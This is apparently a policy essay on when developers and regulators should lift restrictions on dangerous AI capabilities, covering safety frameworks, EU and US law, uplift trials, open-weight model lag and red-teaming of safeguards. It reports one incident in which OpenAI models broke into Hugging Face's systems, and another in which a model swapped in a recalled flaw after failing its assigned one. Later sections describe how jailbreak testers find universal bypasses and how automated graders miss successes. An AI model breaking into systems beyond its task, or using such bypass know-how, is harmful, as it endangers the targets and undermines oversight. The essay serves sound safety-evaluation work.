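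Anthropic still argued in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its own 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On who decides, Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, of the twelve companies, documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Such an officer can object to a release but still works for the company that wants to make it.

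Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives people with low to medium resources is enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. As METR's extract shows, the baseline is a world without generative AI. If a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind releases it only after an internal governance body has found its safety case adequate. The company also warns that its adoption of these protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

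All three companies explain when they will add protections much more clearly than when they will remove them. METR identified nine elements common to frontier safety policies, and conditions for lifting a restriction were not among them. Of the twelve policies, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework has no section on removing protections. It does require a new review when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are releasing the weights, letting users train the model further and adding significant new features. Removing a classifier could be such a change, but smaller adjustments might never trigger a review, even if together they amount to a large change.

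### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to a possibly Critical model for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, but it gave no test figures. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model's capabilities.

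"Cannot rule out" is a low bar for imposing a restriction, and it put the burden on OpenAI to show that Astra was less capable than the company feared. That burden is sensible when a restriction is temporary and the tests are still running. If the restriction lasted indefinitely, the burden would be very hard to meet, because OpenAI regards its test results as lower bounds on Astra's capability.

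OpenAI did say what would end the pause on its internal work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that staff reviewed the paused work item by item and that much of it would stay paused until it had moved to more secure systems. Some of these measures were also a response to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. Its staff had definite requirements to check, though outsiders could not verify that OpenAI had met them.

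The framework set no such condition for the public release. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security such a model needs. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. Its link to the framework led to the announcement of the 2025 version.

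OpenAI can answer that it specified new security controls in August and held back work that did not comply. It continued smaller-scale development under those controls, which is consistent with the framework if the controls count as the missing standard. But the framework it cited still had no Critical standard for misuse safeguards, so the company was setting the requirements for Astra's release in the same weeks that it was deciding whether Astra met them.

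OpenAI published a lot of evidence that Astra is dangerous. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws had appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and exploited two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) that it had found itself. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

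Outsiders can check part of this. ExploitBench is public, and the developers of the affected software can confirm the two zero-days when OpenAI reports them. An outside company, Irregular, also tested Astra's cyber abilities. But ordinary users cannot reproduce the scores in the 1 September post, because they came from Astra with the access meant for approved defenders. On another public test, SEC-Bench Pro, OpenAI found the official grading inaccurate and used its own, so anyone using the official grader could get a different score.

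The case for the safeguards was thinner. On misuse, the 1 September post gives one comparison, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI says in the system card that it designed such prompts to get past earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to do badly. Half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise them. But these tests target the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. If the 91.5% comes from these tests, it does not show how many harmful requests would get through all the safeguards together.

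OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that people inside and outside the company had tried to jailbreak Astra and that OpenAI had worked to fix what they found. On 1 September, OpenAI said a new round of automated red-teaming was still under way, and two days later it reported having carried it out. This order was reasonable for a release on 3 September, but it means OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient before it had all the results.

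OpenAI's strongest argument was that it was not releasing everything. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, but that only a small group of trusted testers had the most powerful cyber abilities. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses even to write proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI therefore had to show only that the public could not easily get at a Critical cyber capability, which is a more modest claim than that the public could safely have one. But this claim relies entirely on the safeguards, for which the published evidence was weakest.

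OpenAI also expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". It was already planning to loosen them but did not say what evidence would persuade it to do so. A low rate of successful jailbreaks, a long period without incidents and complaints from defenders would each support a different decision.

OpenAI comes closer to naming such evidence in its biology assessment. It treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because the model exceeded the warning level on three of four tests. Two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people "may ultimately change this conclusion", but it does not state what result it would need to loosen the restriction.

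OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee may review these decisions. A safety case would address the main weakness in the Astra decision if it stated a tolerable level of risk before the results came in and someone outside OpenAI could read it.

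### What the law requires

American federal law gives developers very little guidance on how a restriction ends. The voluntary review under the executive order of 2 June 2026 can take up to 30 days, but the order reportedly sets no standard for the model to meet. The export controls on Fable 5, by contrast, were compulsory and had no end date.

The European Commission has a more explicit power. Article 93 of the AI Act allows it to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider can avoid a restriction this way, but the article does not set out how the Commission would lift one it had already imposed.

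The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Measure 4.1 requires them to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Measure 4.2 allows them to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. If they do not, they must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before going ahead. This provides a way to lift a restriction, the clearest in any of these laws. Developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they must justify them to the AI Office.

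California's Senate Bill 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can cost up to $1 million, but that it remains unclear what counts as one. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU's Code, and it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for those practices. If a developer's framework has no test for lifting a restriction, the law does not supply one. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

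The law also requires a public report when a developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It is doubtful that this covers restoring a capability. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filters in August, the public got access to new abilities, but the underlying model may not have changed.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have met that test by showing that its safeguards made the risk reasonable, and the test would have applied to restored models as well as new ones. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, instead follows California's approach of disclosure and incident reports, and does not specify how a restriction ends.

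### Who should carry the burden of proof?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has to prove what. One argument for placing the burden on whoever wants to restore a capability is that keeping a restriction a month too long loses defenders a month of work, which can be serious but is usually recoverable, while lifting it too early may give an attacker help with a weapon, and nobody can take that help back. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning in its framework, noting that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

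Developers also have most of the evidence. They can run the model without safeguards and see how people use it, while an outside critic may not be allowed to test it at all. If the critic had to prove that restoring a capability was dangerous, a developer could win the dispute by publishing nothing.

OpenAI has proposed a rule of this kind for the whole industry. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the company's proposal of 30 November, says the rule would require developers to show adequate safeguards before their models cross each new capability threshold. The rule is mainly meant to keep control of systems far more intelligent than people, but one of the reasons for it also applies to misuse. If every developer has to provide the same proof, a cautious company does not lose customers to less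 careful competitors.

The main objection to requiring proof is that some things cannot be proved. Nobody can show that a model has no universal jailbreak, so a strict enough burden of proof makes every temporary restriction permanent. That nearly happened to Fable 5 when officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Such a rule often harms defenders, because attackers can switch to a stolen or unrestricted model, while a hospital's security team is more likely to follow the rules and go without.

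Placing the burden of proof on those who want a restriction lifted also favours whoever imposed it. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 within a day of hearing about Amazon's finding and never published its technical reasons. If Anthropic then had to prove that the model was safe, a poorly supported decision would have stood until someone produced strong evidence against it. A company can make the same mistake by setting a very wide safety margin as a precaution, then requiring much better evidence to narrow the margin than it had for setting it.

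These objections are convincing against a demand for certainty, but much weaker against a demand for reasonable evidence. The developer in the water-treatment example could meet a limit of one success in 50 attempts, and could find out what a limit of one in 1,000 would require. It makes sense for the developer to carry the burden of proof when the feared harm is severe and irreversible, because it has the evidence and the alternative is to learn from a disaster. The amount of proof should then depend on how easily the developer can undo the decision, so publishing a model's weights should require much more proof than running a month's trial with a hundred known customers.

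Whoever imposes a restriction should also have a duty to explain the danger and state what evidence would end the restriction. OpenAI did this for its paused training runs, and the Commerce Department could have done it for Fable 5, in a classified annex if necessary. A fair test is easier to set at that point, before anyone knows which results the developer will be able to produce.

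## How much would the capability add to what attackers already have?

A developer that wants to lift a restriction may argue that attackers would gain little from the capability. Testing that claim requires measuring uplift, the difference between an attacker's chance of success with the model and without it. Testing the model alone gives only half of that comparison. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. But as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

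### Compared with what?

Suppose a criminal group wants to break into a hospital's network, and a model with the capability restored would give it a 30% chance of succeeding within a month. How much the model adds depends on what the group would use without it. The figures below are invented.

| What the group would otherwise use | Chance of success | Gain from the restored model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own skills, with no AI or internet | 2% | 28 points |
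| Internet search, with no AI | 5% | 25 points |
| The best open-weight model | 22% | 8 points |
| The same model with its safeguards on, plus every other tool | 24% | 6 points |

A developer could truthfully say this model raises the group's chances fifteenfold or by a quarter, depending on the baseline. The comparisons without AI measure how much AI has added to the danger in total, and only the comparison with the restricted model measures the effect of restoring the capability. That effect can't be larger than the gain over the open-weight model, because the group can download the open-weight model while the restriction is in force.

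Developers differ in the baseline they use. OpenAI's framework requires it to measure biological uplift against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, published after Fable 5 returned, measures an attacker's gain against the tools available at the time of the assessment, including vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and comparable AI models. A developer needs a fixed baseline to track how far the total danger has risen, and a current one to tell when a restriction has stopped protecting anyone.

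Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs, to show how the comparison changes over time. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that leads a model to find the flaw that month, and assumes that no other tool or model can. The attacker gains a lot, and the jailbreak is serious. If a jailbreak leads a model to do the same thing today, the attacker gains nothing because every scanner detects the flaw, and the jailbreak is only informational on Anthropic's scale.

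Low uplift means that a restriction can't prevent much, not that the capability is harmless. In the Log4Shell example, uplift fell for a reassuring reason. Defenders learned about the flaw at the same time as attackers and have had years to fix it. But if someone published a free model tomorrow that could find unknown flaws as serious as Log4Shell, the gain from tricking Fable 5 into finding them would also fall to zero, and hospitals and banks would be in far more danger than before.

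Public knowledge of a flaw doesn't always protect people either. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did this for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A model adds nothing by finding such a flaw, because the fix already reveals it, but it may add a lot by writing the exploit. Anthropic similarly allows Fable 5 to look for flaws that other models can find but not to generate exploits. Lee's result weakens the case for the ban on generating exploits, at least for browser flaws with published fixes, because an attacker with $1,000 no longer needs Fable 5 to write them.

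### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to several models. In cybersecurity this can come fairly close to measuring uplift, because a model that carries out an attack by itself needs little from its user. But in biology a person still has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions in the usual biology benchmarks, using technical terms. A novice might not know what to ask, or notice when the answer is wrong, so a high score can overstate how much the model helps a novice.

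Developers can also ask specialists to work through a whole task with the model and judge how much further it would take an attacker. This exercise covers steps that short questions leave out, such as recovering from a failed experiment. But the specialists have to imagine working without their own knowledge, and they can be badly wrong about what novices will manage. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came out, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of novices would complete its main tasks using the internet and 27% would do so with AI. About 6% completed them, and AI made no clear difference.

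Only a randomised trial directly measures how people perform both with and without the model. Researchers randomly assign people to one condition or the other and compare how many succeed. These trials are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. By the time researchers publish the results, developers have usually released much stronger models.

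### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet without AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. Together, their tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using the kind of virus that serves as a carrier in gene therapies.

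The researchers had decided in advance to judge the result by how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by about 2.6, or anything in between.

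The interval is so wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, for which 150 participants would have been enough. With the rates they actually saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but leaving out the others partly undoes the random assignment. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In an analysis chosen after the fact, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that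 AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this evidence a tenfold effect on novices is very unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025, but a doubling and no effect at all are both still possible.

The records of what participants did help explain the small effect. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because video shows hand movements better than text does. Some of these obstacles could shrink quickly as models improve and people get used to working with them. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

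### Why skilled groups may gain more

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in biology, although it judged the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons. AI barely helped participants in a trial, but most of the models tested came out a year before Mythos 5, and the participants were a different kind of user from the attackers Anthropic described.

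How much a model adds depends heavily on who uses it. Suppose a project needs both a good design and skilled laboratory work. A novice group has a 10% chance of getting the design right and a 1% chance of managing the laboratory work, so its overall chance is 0.1%. A model that raises the chance of a good design to 50% raises the overall chance to 0.5%. In a trial with 150 such novices, most likely nobody would succeed with or without the model, and the researchers would report no effect. For trained technicians with the same design chances but a 60% chance of managing the laboratory work, the model raises the overall chance from 6% to 30%. It multiplies both groups' chances by five, but adds 24 percentage points for the technicians and only 0.4 for the novices.

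Skilled users can also get more out of the model because they can ask precise questions and discard a wrong DNA sequence before wasting a week on it. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason their result differs from recent demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster. They found no link between biology experience and the benefit of AI in the cell-growing task. But nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of practice with the main techniques, so they were comparing novices with slightly more experienced novices.

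Even an excellent model might add little for skilled attackers, because a trained virologist may already know most of what it could tell them, and a well-funded group can hire people or use specialised software. Anthropic has evidence against this for at least one task, because its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect a virus's outer shell. But that test compared models with one another and did not measure how much faster or further a trained team would get. A trial that gave one set of experts the new model and another set the best specialised tools would come closer to measuring that. Until someone has such results, Anthropic's statement is a reason for caution because the company knows its model well, and Hong and colleagues' trial does little to weaken that reason.

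### How long does a restriction keep its value?

A restriction that protects people well at first loses value as attackers get other tools, especially open-weight models. The time these models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough guide to how long a restriction stays useful.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six when Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on, and because developers of closed models don't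 always release their best ones.

General ability is only a proxy for the capability a developer has restricted. The best 2026 figures on cybersecurity come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, using a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. None of these estimates applies to biology, where the lag could be quite different.

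On these figures, a restriction on cyber capabilities protects people for about six months. AISI describes this as time for defenders to prepare. In software, if trusted defenders can use the restricted model, they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Six months would help much less against a biological threat if the defence were a vaccine that takes years to develop.

The first Mythos model, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, shows that it is hard to estimate even in hindsight how much a capability would have added to what attackers had. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing in the early autumn, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, that it had reached the same level as Mythos. If he is right, the restriction kept that level of ability from attackers for about five months. But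 if Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, which was in mid-September at the latest, the model matched the closed models of March or earlier, which were weaker than Mythos. At the end of October Lambert still largely stood by his view, but a wave of newly disclosed critical vulnerabilities had made him nervous about it.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than two months later. AISI found that Sol failed every time on the simulated network that Astra took over in every completed run. An open-weight model six months behind Astra might therefore be unable to carry out an attack that Astra carries out reliably. According to Help Net Security, a successful run with Astra typically cost $429, so price would not have stopped many attackers. The test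 was easier for the models because no human defenders were watching and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems directly. Even so, restricting Astra's cyber abilities probably protected people more than a lag of a few months suggests.

These lags show how old the closed models are that open-weight developers have now matched, but nobody can use them to predict when someone will match the newest. AISI says its July figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. Closed models keep improving, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's index in the autumn. But once attackers can download a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, blocking Fable 5.2 from finding the same kind achieves little, however far ahead it is at other things.

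A developer therefore needs to compare models on the particular task it has restricted. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still well behind the strongest closed American models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 followed in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve the most dangerous result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's release was therefore no reason for a developer to lift a restriction on writing complete exploits for Chrome.

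Kimi K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest closed models, but in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack. An attacker needs only one success, and if each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one. The simulated network had no defenders, and real ones might notice the failed attempts. Even so, comparing average scores would make Kimi K3 look less useful to an attacker than it is.

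### When others already offer the capability

A developer can use comparisons with other available models to argue that its restriction no longer protects anyone. Anthropic applies this argument in its rules for Fable 5. It aims to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many of those models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is beneficial to let Fable 5 find it too, because defenders can then fix it. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it compared Fable 5 with weaker models after the Amazon report.

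The argument is sound when attackers can already do the same task about as reliably and cheaply with a tool that nobody can take away from them. An open-weight model can meet that description, and users can often reverse its refusal training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. A long simulated attack using DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

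A competitor's closed model is much weaker support for restoring a capability, because the competitor can restrict it. Suppose two developers offer closed models, and an attacker has a 30% chance of success with either model and a 10% chance with neither. If only one developer restricts its model, the attacker switches to the other and still has a 30% chance, so each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing. But if both restricted their models, the attacker's chance would fall to 10%. If each developer keeps the capability available because the other does, both are using availability that they create together as an excuse.

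Anthropic's rule is vulnerable to this problem because "widely available" models can include closed ones. If OpenAI adopted the same rule, each company would count the other's releases as part of what attackers already have. A stricter version would count only what attackers would still have if every developer that relies on this argument restricted its model. In practice, that mostly means open-weight models and ordinary hacking tools.

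Even then, small steps can add up, as they can under OpenAI's rule on competitors. If each of ten successive releases multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1.2, a chance that started at 5% ends at about 31%, although each release adds only between one and about five percentage points. If each developer compares its model only with the previous one, none of them will find a large increase. Comparing every model with a fixed starting point as well, as OpenAI does in biology, would reveal the total increase.

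Open-weight releases can build up in the same way. UK AISI and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 steps of the simulated company attack, and that Kimi K3, released about a month later, completed six more. By the autumn, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was writing Firefox exploits. Each developer could have pointed to the previous model and called its own a modest improvement. Each release gives developers of closed models a reason to reconsider what they still need to block. But the next open-weight developer should give less weight to the argument that others already offer the capability, because any extra ability it publishes will remain available permanently.

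A developer that counts only tools nobody can withdraw may keep blocking a task that attackers can already do with a competitor's closed model. During that time, the restriction mainly hinders defenders. But judging by the 2026 cybersecurity figures, an open-weight model is likely to match an ordinary closed one within months, and the developer can then lift the restriction without relying on its competitor's choices.

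## What can red-teaming show about the safeguards?

A developer that wants to restore a capability has to rely on its safeguards, unless attackers can already do the same task with tools that nobody can withdraw. Red-teaming tests those safeguards by having people attack them. What the results show depends heavily on who attacks, what they try to get and how long they have.

### Setting up the exercise

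The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, describes five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, then lists the safeguards it plans to use. It gathers evidence that they work, plans how it will keep reassessing them, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Stating the requirement before gathering evidence keeps the developer from adjusting it to fit the results. AISI also wants third parties to run some of the attacks or review the developer's own evidence.

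*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the details for an imaginary developer. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that cover the steps an attacker would take. For an attack on a water-treatment plant, the requests might run from breaking into the office network to disabling an alarm. If the experts choose only blatant requests, the classifier will catch them easily and the safeguards will look better than they are.

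The testers then attack all the safeguards together, except that the developer does not actually ban their accounts. If it did, they would spend their time opening new ones instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer tell testers when it would have banned them and add a time penalty. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

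The testers should be better at breaking the safeguards than the attackers the developer fears. Clymer and colleagues combine skilled contractors with a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays anyone who reports a working attack. The contractors earn a bonus if they succeed and own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder gains if the model passes. They know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker would, and can use anything that attacker could, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget.

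The exercise also needs a measure of success. In this design, graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the one the model gives without safeguards. Testers don't know the right answer in advance, but they can submit as often as every five minutes and see their score each time. A real attacker gets no such feedback and might lose weeks to a wrong answer, so the exercise probably makes attacks look easier than they are, which is safer than making them look harder.

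The result is a curve for each tester of requests answered against hours of effort, which can show jumps that an average success rate would hide. For example, one tester might get 2 of 50 requests answered after 30 hours, then find a universal jailbreak and have 45 answered by the end of the next day.

After repairing the safeguards, the developer has to test them again with more than the attack that prompted the repair. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variations of a successful jailbreak and giving each to a different tester, to learn how long the repaired safeguards hold against someone who starts from a known weakness.

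### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

A report that red-teamers found no universal jailbreak means that certain people, working for a certain time, did not find anything that met a certain definition. Definitions vary. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 defined a universal jailbreak as anything that lets a user work with the model as if its safeguards were absent. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, counts a technique as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. A technique that unlocked 80% of the harmful cyber requests, but produced somewhat less detailed answers, would be universal for FAR.AI but probably not for Anthropic.

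A search for universal jailbreaks can also find none while narrower attacks succeed. Fable 5's bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, yet Amazon's researchers had their narrower bypass within about two days of the launch. An attacker who needs one exploit for one company's server does not need a universal jailbreak.

A total of 1,000 hours is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers divided it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early classifier. Of the 339 people who got past the classifier on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours and that they averaged 50. If a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 took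 as much work, 100 people spending ten hours each would not find one, but 20 people spending 50 hours each would have enough time to.

In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak of a model with the same kind of safeguard, but the public challenge then produced four successes. The larger number of participants may not fully explain the difference, because Anthropic may have changed the classifier in between. Even so, 3,000 hours without a success did not mean that the approach was secure. In an undated talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that the institute had so far jailbroken every model it had tried to test.

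A successful jailbreak doesn't always get an attacker everything the model could provide. On seven of the eight questions in the challenge, the winning answers contained less of the important detail than the same model gave without safeguards. Anthropic takes this as a sign that jailbreaks make models less capable, but it also points out that testers moved on as soon as they had a passing grade; an attacker with a real project would keep going.

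### Four models, the same attacks

Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, which gives little evidence of how they compare with other developers' safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. The researchers broke mostly public jailbreaking methods into 67 components and recombined them (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on small samples of the requests and used the full set only for combinations that passed.

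| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

For cyber requests alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report counts a jailbreak that works in only one of the five domains. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit on the cost to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's method. The true cost could be much higher, or there may be no such jailbreak for that method to find.

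The expert's results show how much the cost depends on the attacker's skill. About 6% of the random combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Someone with experience would probably succeed within a few attempts on either model, so the costs in the table apply to an attacker who knows very little.

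FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It tested a sample of the known attacks and held some back, and its dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what one would sell for. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because these cost too much to run at this scale, but they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The results are therefore least informative about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best, because the test omitted the attacks most likely to defeat them. The test also covered only conversations, although much of the concern about cyberattacks is about long tasks in which a model uses tools.

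GPT-5.6 Sol had a clean result when FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and also worked on the leaderboard, so he had no reason to play down the leaderboard's result.

Grading errors may also have hidden some successes. Automated graders decided whether each answer counted, and FAR.AI checked them against human judgements of 600 attempts. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% needed. In biology the graders missed a third of the real successes, so even a perfect technique would score 67%. The misses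 can't be spread quite that evenly, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the errors make safeguards look stronger than they are. A developer that uses automated graders in its own tests should check for the same problem.

The grading can also err in the other direction, by counting a model as broken when it confidently gives useless instructions. The people who checked the graders were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, and they required an answer to be specific enough for an expert to check, but not to be correct. The leaderboard shows how cheaply someone can get Grok 4.5 to comply, not how much the answers would help an attacker.

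### Why a cost is not a probability

A classifier that blocks 99.9% of harmful requests in a test may block almost none of a particular attacker's. The test measures how the classifier handles the testers' mixture of requests, much as an engineer tests a sample of bolts to estimate how often the rest will break under a given load. The estimate works for bolts because nobody is searching the bridge for the weakest one. Attackers do search for requests that the classifier misses, and an attacker who finds the remaining 0.1% will use nothing else.

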